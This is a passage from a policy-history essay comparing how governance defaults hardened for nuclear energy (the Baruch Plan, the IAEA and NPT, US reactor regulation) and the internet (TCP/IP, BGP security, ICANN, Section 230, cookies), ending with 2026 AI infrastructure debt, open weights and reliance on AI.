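Only states could change the principle of sovereignty, by treaty. The two international bodies' power over technical rules was still enough for safety, because a crash is hard to miss and investigators can often trace it to a cause that a new rule can address. Regulators had no such clear sign when a railway rate slowly ruined a town, or when a college radio station lost a few more hours of airtime each year.

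## Nuclear energy: an early plan that failed and a later, narrower system

The states that signed the 1919 aviation convention gave up very little. In 1946, by contrast, the United States proposed that every country hand over its uranium, its most dangerous nuclear plants and eventually any atomic bombs to an international authority. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and had used them to destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki less than a year earlier.

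Political leaders knew about this choice before the public knew the technology existed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how, in 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt about a postwar arms race. That September, two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years. They suggested sharing scientific information and letting an international organisation inspect nuclear work.

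### What the authority would have owned

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official there, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority. Consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of its report, which the committee completed in March. The committee proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and own the stockpiles, the plants that separate uranium for bombs, and the large reactors that make plutonium. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Countries could run research reactors, and later power stations, with a licence and leased fuel from the Authority.

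The consultants chose ownership because they did not think inspection would work by itself. If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector would have to prove that some of it was going to a bomb. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation. Under that rule, in the words of Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". Ownership would also help the Authority recruit good scientists, who were more likely to join an organisation that did research than one that only checked other people's work.

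The Authority would spread its plants among several countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have warning and could take over the ones on theirs. The system would therefore not depend entirely on trust once it was running.

The consultants assumed they could "denature" the leased fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is not possible. The whole division of labour depended on a line between safe and dangerous activities, and that line was less clear than it seemed.

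### Punishment and the order of steps

President Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He kept the Authority, but left more of the mining and refining to private companies and added penalties.

Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the speech he gave to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He wanted countries to agree in advance on punishments for five offences:

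- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- possessing or separating material suitable for one;
- seizing the Authority's property or a plant it had licensed;
- interfering with its work;
- running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one.

Baruch's plan would have stopped the five permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to protect an offender. He wanted enforcement to be fast because he estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months.

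The United States would stop making bombs only after countries had agreed on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set punishments for violations. It would then dispose of its existing bombs under the terms of the treaty and give the Authority its full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy. Baruch set no dates for these steps.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

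### Why the plan failed

Both sides had good reason to fear the other's timetable. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits while the United States was still making bombs. If the Americans then walked out, they would have kept their arsenal and known which Soviet sites to target. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, compared this to asking the Soviet Union to show its only two cards, its uranium and its scientific progress, before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before they could reliably detect a secret Soviet programme.

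Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early survey of Soviet resources as one reason Baruch's version was more hawkish. But the original report also made control of raw materials the Authority's first job. Its chapter on the transition (also reproduced by Atomic Archive) reassured Americans that they would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down, because the existing plants would still be in the United States. The Soviet Union would probably have objected to this order of steps even if Baruch had changed nothing.

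Inspection involved a similar conflict. A search thorough enough to reassure the United States would have revealed the locations of Soviet plants to American bombers and let foreigners into a closed society. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any form of monitoring could have satisfied both governments.

Baruch spent much of his effort trying to remove the Security Council veto over punishment for violations, which mattered less in practice. Critics, including Acheson, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the council's rules were. But the Soviet Union had reason to worry about an authority whose members would mostly be American allies. Baruch had told the public that removing the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise.

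The two governments were also falling out over Eastern Europe and Iran, and the discovery of Soviet spies had made Americans more protective of their secrets. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb because their shrinking army could not have stopped a Soviet invasion of western Europe. They also thought they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and that its industry was too backward to catch up soon.

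The UN commission voted on Baruch's proposals at the end of December 1946. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, its abstention ended the plan's chances.

### Could it ever have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses Stalin's papers to reach a similar view of Soviet intentions. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for international inspection bodies within the Security Council's system, but Holloway does not think this shows that Stalin expected or wanted an agreement. Forty years later Gromyko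 said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

Some historians doubt American sincerity as well. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock's view that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda, although they give several other possible motives. They also cite Vladislav Zubok's speculation that Soviet leaders might have been more accommodating if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, which would have been a much larger change than a better speech by Baruch.

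The evidence that Stalin would have refused in 1946 is strong. It is weaker for 1944, when Bohr wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the project before anyone had used a bomb. Stalin already knew about it from his spies, so an offer might have changed little, but nobody made one. If no version of the plan was acceptable to both governments, international ownership was never possible, and noticing the problem early could not have helped. In 1946 the people in charge could see the choice but had no safe way to act on it together.

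### What came instead

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, five years after Bush and Conant's estimate. After that, governments pursued more limited goals, each of which accepted something the 1946 plan had tried to prevent.

| By this date | No longer achievable | Still achievable |
|---|---|---|
| 1949: Soviet test | International control while only one country had bombs | Keeping the number of nuclear powers small |
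| 1957: International Atomic Energy Agency | International ownership of all uranium and large reactors | Checking that countries used civilian plants for civilian purposes |
| 1968: Non-Proliferation Treaty | Limiting the bomb to two or three countries, since five had tested one | Persuading most other countries not to build one |
| 1997: stronger inspections | Relying on countries to declare all their nuclear plants | Looking for the plants they had not declared |

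In December 1953 President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, an offer to share nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that geologists had by then found far more uranium than expected in 1946, so controlling the mines was no longer practical. Eisenhower also proposed an international agency to manage and distribute nuclear material. It opened in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but it mainly promoted and inspected nuclear activities that others owned.

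Sharing reactors also spread the skills and materials for making bombs. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Under the treaty, countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology.

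Inspectors compare a country's records with the material they find, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved it between visits. They need to notice if enough material for one bomb goes missing, which the agency puts at eight kilograms for plutonium. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the inspectors cannot punish violations themselves, so the agency's board reports them to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Any permanent member can still veto either, which is the problem Baruch wanted to remove.

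Inspectors working under this system missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Iraq had joined the treaty, and they regularly visited the nuclear material it declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that it had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at a site they already inspected. Iraq had hidden much of its programme for years, although the consultants of 1946 had thought that a programme running all the way from mine to bomb would be too large to hide.

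In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that requires countries to declare more of their nuclear activities. It lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take samples from surfaces, where traces of uranium can reveal secret work. But it applies only to countries that accept it, and Iran had not accepted it in 2002, when an opposition group, rather than the IAEA, exposed secret nuclear facilities there.

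Nine countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped to keep the number down, but so did American promises to defend allies and pressure on countries such as South Korea and Taiwan. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty also didn't stop the countries that already had bombs from building more. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, the stock of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, and it kept rising for years after the treaty took effect in 1970.

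### The Atomic Energy Commission

While the UN discussed Baruch's plan, Congress created the US Atomic Energy Commission in August 1946 to run the American programme. A 1954 law let private companies own reactors. The Commission now had to both encourage this new industry and decide whether its plants were safe.

The two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The Commission's safety advisers thought there was too little evidence that it could run safely there, but the Commission let construction begin and at first withheld the advisers' report. Trade unions sued and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, although very little radioactive material escaped.

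In 1957, Congress had also limited the industry's liability for accidents, because insurers would not cover the full risk. The limit was supposed to be temporary, but Congress has kept renewing it.

In the early 1970s public hearings revealed that some of the Commission's own experts doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work. In 1974 Congress voted to split the agency, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety in January 1975. By then American utilities had ordered more than 200 reactors, nearly all of the same basic type.

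### Did the navy choose the reactor?

That type was the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to carry heat and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Britain and France began with reactors that used graphite and gas, and Canada developed one that used heavy water, a rarer form that absorbs fewer neutrons.

In *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argued that light-water reactors won mainly because the US Navy had adopted them early. Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme, needed a compact reactor for submarines, and the first nuclear submarine went to sea with a light-water reactor in 1955. When the Atomic Energy Commission wanted a civilian power station quickly, it turned to Rickover's team, whose plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, opened in 1957. Manufacturers already had experience with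 the design, and from 1963 they sold about a dozen plants at fixed prices, taking heavy losses to establish a market. Each new plant gave engineers more experience with light water, and the other designs fell further behind. In 1969 France abandoned its own reactor design and switched to light water.

This resembles Arthur's model of increasing returns, except that the navy's choice of design was deliberate rather than random, and its purpose had little to do with generating cheap electricity. Light-water reactors also need enriched uranium, which the early British and Canadian designs did not, and the United States had large enrichment plants left over from its weapons programme. Light water would therefore have had an advantage in America even without submarines.

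Cowan's claim that light water may have been an inferior choice is harder to establish. As Liebowitz and Margolis argue about such stories in general, it requires evidence that an available alternative would have done better. Britain's later gas-cooled reactors offer little support. Construction of the first, Dungeness B, began in the mid-1960s, but the plant produced no electricity until 1983. A gas-cooled plant in Colorado was also unreliable and closed after about ten years. Cowan's supporters can reply that engineers never had as much practice with these designs as with light water, which is true but makes it almost impossible to test which was better.

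Operators have to shut down a light-water reactor to change its fuel, which makes it easier for inspectors to notice if somebody removes plutonium. Canada's heavy-water reactors, by contrast, can refuel while running. The U.S. Navy chose the light-water design for its submarines, and that choice may have made the IAEA's work easier.

### What the nuclear analogy can show about AI

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from this history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the analogy and finds three uses for it that don't require AI to be much like nuclear technology. The analogy provides concepts such as deterrence, helps identify approaches that may fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously because governments once considered something similar.

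Nuclear history cannot show that an institution would work again. AI is mostly software, developed by private companies, with uses throughout the economy. There is also no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Nobody can rerun the early nuclear negotiations with a different offer. Hatz concludes that the analogy is useful despite these differences. However, the review covers only works by people who already thought the comparison worth making, so it can't establish whether nuclear history is a better guide than, say, aviation.

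Hatz also reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded where Baruch's plan had failed because, by 1968, each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The Soviet Union had seen Baruch's plan as a way to preserve an American lead. On this argument, talks between the United States and China on AI are unlikely to produce a binding agreement until both see restraint as in their own interest.

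The most specific idea borrowed from nuclear governance is to control advanced computer chips as governments control nuclear material. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that only countries with certified AI regulation should be able to import these chips. He notes that many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, while even the most specialised nuclear equipment on the international control list has at least six manufacturers. But chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and people can copy a trained AI model without the chips that produced it. The planners of 1946 also thought they had found a scarce material to control, until geologists found more uranium. Belfield accepts that his proposal would be much less useful if developers found ways to train powerful models with less computing power.

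### The four dates

| | Nuclear weapons | American power reactors |
|---|---|---|
| First public use | 1945 | 1957, for the first full-scale civilian plant |
| Setting of the main default | 1946–49: countries own their bombs and nuclear material | Mid-1960s: light-water reactors |
| First dedicated institution | 1946: UN Atomic Energy Commission, which could only make proposals | 1946: US Atomic Energy Commission |
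| First institution with power to change the default | None for countries with bombs; 1970 for treaty members without them, in part | 1946: US Atomic Energy Commission |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is a partial success because it restricts what most countries may do with nuclear material but leaves ownership with them. It also depends on their continued consent, since a member can withdraw with three months' notice. For reactors, the Atomic Energy Commission had the money and authority to support alternatives to light water from the start, and it funded several. But it backed the first full-scale light-water plant, and the separate safety regulator that replaced it in 1975 had no mandate to reconsider that choice.

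## The internet: a decision to leave governance to engineers and firms

The US government paid for both the first nuclear reactors and the network that grew into the internet. It put a commission in charge of nuclear energy, but in the 1990s it handed the internet to private organisations and announced that it wanted them to take the lead.

The internet's defaults formed in three layers at different times. One layer is the protocols, the technical rules by which computers exchange data. Another is the system that assigns names and numeric addresses so that no two users have the same one. The third is conduct, which covers what companies may do online, who is liable for harm and how services make money.

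### Protocols: the switch of 1983

A Pentagon research agency built the ARPANET, a computer network that was in regular use by 1971. Its original protocol could not handle newer radio and satellite networks, so researchers designed a pair of protocols called TCP/IP to connect them all. *NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) set a deadline of 1 January 1983 for every computer on the ARPANET to switch to TCP/IP.

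The computers could not all convert on the same day, so relay machines that used both protocols passed messages between those that had converted and those that had not. Postel estimated the load on the relays by multiplying the number of computers that had only the old protocol by the number that had only the new one. If the 200 computers split evenly, the load would be 100 × 100, or 10,000. If most of them ran both protocols for a while, the load would peak at 85 × 45, or 3,825, and fall to zero by the end of 1982. He called these numbers speculative, but the switch worked. Some sites got a few extra months, and then the administrators cut off any that had not converted.

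Southern railways had coordinated a similar change in 1886, but the Pentagon could exclude anyone who refused and had only about 250 computers to convert.

Nobody has since managed to move the whole internet to a new protocol on a set date. The version of the internet protocol in use since 1983 allows about 4.3 billion addresses, which is too few. Engineers designed a replacement, IPv6, in 1998 (Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services, matching IPv4* (2026)). A computer that has only the old version can't communicate directly with one that has only IPv6, and no authority could set a date for everyone to change. Network operators had already invested in the old version, and they found ways for many devices to share one address.

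*18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that 50.10% of Google's users reached it over IPv6 on 28 March 2026. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) puts the worldwide figure at 42%, after weighting each country by its number of internet users. APNIC, which distributes addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, doesn't regard the slow pace as a failure. Established operators wanted a return on their old equipment, and newer ones, such as India's Reliance Jio, often started with IPv6 because it was cheaper for them.

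### Protocols: security left for later

*The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988) lists seven goals for the internet's design in order of importance. The first was to keep working when parts of the network failed, and the last was to account for who used what. In comments added in 2013, Clark noted that the list never mentions security, and that the discussion of failures contains no hint that somebody might cause them on purpose. When he proposed goals for a new design around 2008, he put security first.

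The decision to leave encryption out of TCP/IP was partly deliberate. Vint Cerf, who helped design the protocol, has said he had already spent five years on it and did not want to stop to add encryption, which he thought engineers could add later. KnowBe4's *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws* relays his account and adds that the National Security Agency resisted encrypting TCP/IP in 1978.

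Adding security later has been slow, especially in routing. The internet consists of about 74,000 independent networks, and each uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. Two engineers sketched BGP on three napkins in January 1989 as a quick fix, according to a summary from Boston University. BGP can't check whether a network is entitled to the addresses it announces, so one network can receive traffic meant for another. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director's *Roadmap to Enhancing Internet Routing Security* (2024) says that most such incidents are accidents, but that thieves have also diverted traffic deliberately to steal cryptocurrency.

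Politicians heard about the flaw as early as 1998, when a hacker told Congress that he could use it to bring down the internet in 30 minutes. The Washington Post's *These hackers warned the Internet would become a security disaster. Nobody listened* (2015) describes the hearing, at which Senator Fred Thompson said, "We're going to have to do something about it." In 2003 the Bush administration called a fix a "vital interest", but *Internet Traffic "Hijackings" Remain Unfixed Flaw* (Isenberg, 2010) reported that very little had happened by 2010.

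The main fix is for whoever holds a block of addresses to publish a signed statement of which network may announce it, and for other networks to reject announcements that contradict it. Boston University's *Border Gateway Protocol and insecurity* put adoption at 5% around 2015. Signed statements first covered a majority of routes under the older address system on 1 May 2024 (NANOG, *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, 2024), and covered 60.3% in February 2026 (APNIC, *Routing security in APAC*, 2026). China's coverage rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026, after its national registry published statements for the big Chinese operators (Kentik, *China Rolls out the ROAs*).

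The second step lags. By APNIC's measure, only 26.6% of its test points reject false announcements. *Beyond origin validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 28,000 networks, 36.2% of which did no checking. Protection is stronger than these numbers suggest, because many of the largest networks do check. Kentik finds that false announcements now rarely spread to more than a third of the internet.

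But the fix verifies only where a route begins. Another protocol would verify the whole path, but almost nobody uses it because a single network on the path that hasn't adopted it strips out the security information. Servillo and colleagues see this as a collective action problem, since each operator bears its own costs while the benefits go to everyone.

The system that translates domain names into addresses has the same weakness, since a forged answer can send someone to the wrong computer. Engineers have had a secure version for about 20 years. In 2025, 36% of lookups checked for forgery, but only 7% of domain names had the signatures that make checking possible, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026).

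Encryption of web pages spread much faster. A website could add it without waiting for anyone else, free certificates became available in 2015, and browsers began to warn people about sites without it. Cerf was partly right that security could come later, since it came quickly where one party could adopt it alone and benefit immediately.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that was supposed to count the computers on the internet. It copied itself uncontrollably and infected 5–10% of them within a day. Clark was chairing a meeting of network engineers when the news arrived (HSToday's *A Flaw In the Design*).

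Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency set up an emergency coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Experts fighting the worm had struggled to reach one another, and the centre gave them one place to report attacks and share fixes. Other countries copied the idea. In 1990 a jury found Morris guilty under a 1986 computer fraud law, the first such conviction, and a judge sentenced him to probation, a fine and community service.

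Few institutions in these histories appeared so quickly. The centre could warn people and coordinate repairs, but it could not require anyone to write safer software or install a fix. Like the Massachusetts railway board of 1869, it relied on persuasion.

### Names and numbers

For years Postel kept the internet's master lists of addresses more or less by himself, under a government contract. From 1993 Network Solutions had the exclusive right to register names ending in .com, and in 1995 it began charging $50 a year for each. Names became valuable, and trademark owners, foreign governments and engineers wanted a say in who got them.

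In January 1998 Postel asked the operators of the root servers, the machines that hold the top level of the directory, to take their data from his computer instead of one run by Network Solutions. Eight of the twelve did, but he reversed the change after the White House objected. One respected engineer had been able to redirect the system by email, so it was unclear who was in charge.

Later that year the government turned to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private non-profit company in California. ICANN's power comes from contracts. A company that runs a domain ending such as .com needs an agreement with ICANN and can lose that role if it breaks the agreement. The US government supervised ICANN until 2016.

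ICANN has power over this default but can be slow to use it. Several national registries, including Switzerland's, have automated the signatures that secure domain names. Registries for endings such as .com, which has 159.4 million names, need ICANN's approval to do the same. In early 2026, engineers were still finishing the guidelines they hoped would persuade ICANN to approve the change.

### Light regulation as a stated policy

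In the late 1980s the National Science Foundation ran the main American backbone, the long-distance lines that connected smaller networks, and allowed only research and educational traffic on it. Congress loosened this rule in 1992. Private carriers took over, and the foundation closed its backbone in April 1995.

Congress then gave internet companies legal protection. In 1995 a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its forums. The ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which became law in February 1996, bars treating online services as the publishers of what their users post and protects them when they remove material in good faith. It also declares that US policy is to keep the internet's free market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

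The White House went further in July 1997 with its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which said that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. It preferred self-regulation on privacy, but warned that the government might have to do more if this failed. American officials therefore considered regulating the internet and decided against it.

In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission reported that only 20% of the websites it sampled even partly followed all four of its basic privacy principles. It asked Congress for a privacy law. Congress did not pass one, and in 2001 the commission's new chairman dropped the request.

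### How tracking became the default

Lou Montulli, an engineer at Netscape, invented the cookie in 1994. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser so that the site can recognise the browser later, for example to remember what is in a shopping basket. Browsers also accepted cookies from other companies with material on the page, such as advertising firms, so a firm that supplied advertisements to a thousand sites could follow the same browser across all of them.

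In February 1997 the internet's standards engineers published a standard, co-written by Montulli, that required browser makers to block third-party cookies unless the user chose otherwise. Advertising firms objected, Netscape and Microsoft kept allowing the cookies by default, and the engineers had no way to enforce the standard.

Advertising had also paid for American radio, but stations could not tell advertisers what each listener had done that week. The industry reports that online advertising in the United States brought in about $267 million in 1996 and $259 billion in 2024. More users gave firms more data, which they used to aim advertisements better. The revenue paid for more free services, which attracted more users.

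Europe changed the law first. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applied from May 2018, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, and regulators can fine it up to 4% of its worldwide revenue. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and found that they used 15% fewer outside technology firms for EU visitors a week after the law took effect. But sites tended to keep the biggest of these firms, so the market became 17% more concentrated, which benefited Google and Facebook. Both changes had mostly disappeared by the end of 2018, although some effect on advertising firms lasted.

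Guy Aridor and colleagues studied a company that collected data from travel websites. After the law took effect, the company could observe about 12.5% fewer consumers but could follow the rest for longer. Many of those who opted out had probably been deleting their cookies already. The law also hurt small developers. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store left the market and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have handled data poorly, but the study suggests that users also lost useful ones.

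The Digital Services Act of 2022 bans using profiling to target advertisements at children, or using sensitive data such as religion or health to target them at anyone. It also requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create. Neither law ended advertising based on personal data. Apple may have disrupted such advertising more in 2021, when it made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps. Most users refused, and Facebook's owner expected the change to reduce its revenue by about $10 billion the next year. Apple could do this because it controlled the device, much as the Pentagon had controlled the ARPANET.

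### What the California report infers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by academics whom Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice in September 2024, uses the internet as one of its main historical cases. It argues that engineers wrote the first protocols for a small, trusted community, and that those choices limited what anyone could do later. After the Morris worm, policymakers dealt with individual incidents instead of structural reform, so much of the oversight fell to the courts. By 2002, in the report's account, the flaws were "locked in". The report concludes that governments should assess risks and build safety into AI early, because the opportunity may not last. It acknowledges that AI differs from the internet, since developers can test a model in isolation and have more control over its release.

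The routing evidence supports much of this, but the worm is a weaker example. It exploited errors in common programs and easily guessed passwords, so secure protocols would not have stopped it. The report also confusingly says the missed opportunity costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", then cites consumer losses of 0.9–4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions. Neither figure separates the effects of early design from ordinary fraud.

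It is also uncertain whether anyone could have secured the network in time. The Pentagon had the authority in 1983, but encryption needed a lot of computing power. Servillo and colleagues say that this need for computing power was still the main obstacle to secure routing in 2011. They add that designs stronger than today's failed because operators could not adopt them gradually. A more realistic aim in 1983 would have been a protocol that was easier to upgrade.

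### The case for restraint

Other scholars draw the opposite lesson from the same decades. The law professor Anupam Chander argued in 2014 that American law made Silicon Valley's success possible by protecting companies from liability for what their users did and imposing few privacy requirements, while European and Asian law exposed their rivals to more risk. A site that hosts millions of posts could hardly have checked each one before publication. There is some evidence on privacy too. Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker found that after European countries adopted privacy rules in the early 2000s, banner advertisements there became about 65% less effective at getting people to say they would buy the product.

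But American companies had other advantages, including more venture capital and a large market with one language. In 2000 the EU gave hosting companies similar but more conditional protection, and it did not produce a company like Google. Restraint towards internet companies also depended on firm regulation of telephone companies, which American regulators had barred from blocking new data services on their lines.

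The argument for restraint is strongest for Section 230, because without it there might have been far fewer places to post. The argument is weaker for tracking, because search advertising can work from the words a person has just typed, so it could probably have paid for many free services even if browsers had blocked third-party cookies in 1997. The argument hardly applies to routing, since a government could have required large networks to check routes without making it harder to start a website. The California report and Chander can both be largely right, because the report draws mostly on protocols while Chander draws mostly on conduct.

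### The four dates

| | Protocols | Names and numbers | Conduct and business models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public use | 1971, for researchers | 1985, for the first .com names | 1991, for the World Wide Web |
| Setting of the main default | 1983 for TCP/IP, 1989 for routing without checks | 1998: a private body that governs by contract | 1996–97: little liability for users' posts, and tracking unless the user objects |
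| First dedicated institution | 1986: Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes voluntary standards | 1998: ICANN | 1995: EU law requiring data protection authorities; none in the United States |
| First institution with power to change the default | The Pentagon, until the ARPANET closed in 1990; none since | The US government, through its contracts, and later ICANN | 2018: EU data protection authorities; no federal equivalent in the United States |

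The Pentagon gave up its control of the protocols about a year after the two engineers sketched BGP, so nobody could order a fix when the flaw became important. Engineers objected to tracking through third-party cookies within three years of the cookie's invention, but another 21 years passed before any regulator could impose fines large enough to worry the biggest companies.

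## General AI: which arrangements are becoming hard to reverse

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so most people have known general AI for only about four years. In that time, companies, governments and users have settled into arrangements that a future institution might want to change. Six of these look like possible defaults, and by December 2026 some had become much harder to reverse than others.

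### Data centres and the debt behind them

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets from July to September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies expected to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year.

These companies used to pay for such spending easily from their earnings. In the first nine months of 2025, their operations brought in $144 billion more than they invested. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on a Turkish finance site, puts the difference for the same months of 2026 at $1.3 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has spent more cash than it brought in for two quarters in a row. It borrowed $28.7 billion in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*.

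In November 2026 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank expected the biggest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds that year (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). That would be more than twice the 2025 total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). The Bank also put these companies' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, which counts debt as well as money promised through leases, purchase commitments and guarantees (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026).

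The buildings and chips are fairly adaptable. A data centre can quickly switch to a different model, and its chips go out of date within a few years, whereas railway track lasts for decades. The debt is harder to reverse. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) describes a loop in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes AI more capable, and the hope of higher productivity attracts more finance. The account is conceptual and Herrera does not test it, but it shows that if a government restricted development, the losers would be lenders and shareholders who have paid for growth that hasn't happened yet.

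Investors could also reverse this default without government help. Share prices fell sharply in November, and Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that some private lenders have become more selective about data-centre deals.

### The number of frontier developers

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that training one of the most capable models may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which few companies can afford. There is no agreed count of frontier developers, because it depends on how close a company has to be to the best model. Five American developers signed a White House accord in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

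Newcomers can still get fairly close. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 that month on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Xiaomi, a Chinese company better known for its phones, reported 46.3 for its own model.

Financial deals increasingly tie the leading companies together. According to an Arab News opinion article, *The long road to a post-AI world*, the chipmaker Nvidia disclosed in August 2026 that it might have to pay up to $105 billion in connection with an Ohio data centre that OpenAI leases. A regulator that restricted one of these companies would have to consider the effect on the others. But a handful of developers is much easier to oversee than hundreds, so a government might want the number to stay small.

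### Published weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once thousands of people have downloaded them, nobody can recall every copy.

The Bank of England warned in November that open-weight models may be cheaper to run than others, and that users can more easily disable or remove their safeguards (World Journal, *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*). Once a developer has published such a model, the release cannot be reversed. But governments can still decide whether developers may publish the next one, and old models matter less as better ones appear.

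### Reliance on AI

Alphabet announced in October 2026 that its Gemini assistant had reached a billion users. Its models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens (pieces of words) a minute, four times as many as a year earlier, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*.

Firms have moved more slowly. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis cited in August. In a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, only 37% said AI was contributing to their firms' operating profits, according to Arab News.

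Many governments want to rely more on AI. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) reviews national AI strategies from 13 African countries and 35 speeches and public statements. All 13 strategies strongly promoted AI as a means of development, while six contained little about safety. Hardly any of the material covered the risk of depending on technology that other countries control. These documents show what governments hope for, which may differ from what they do.

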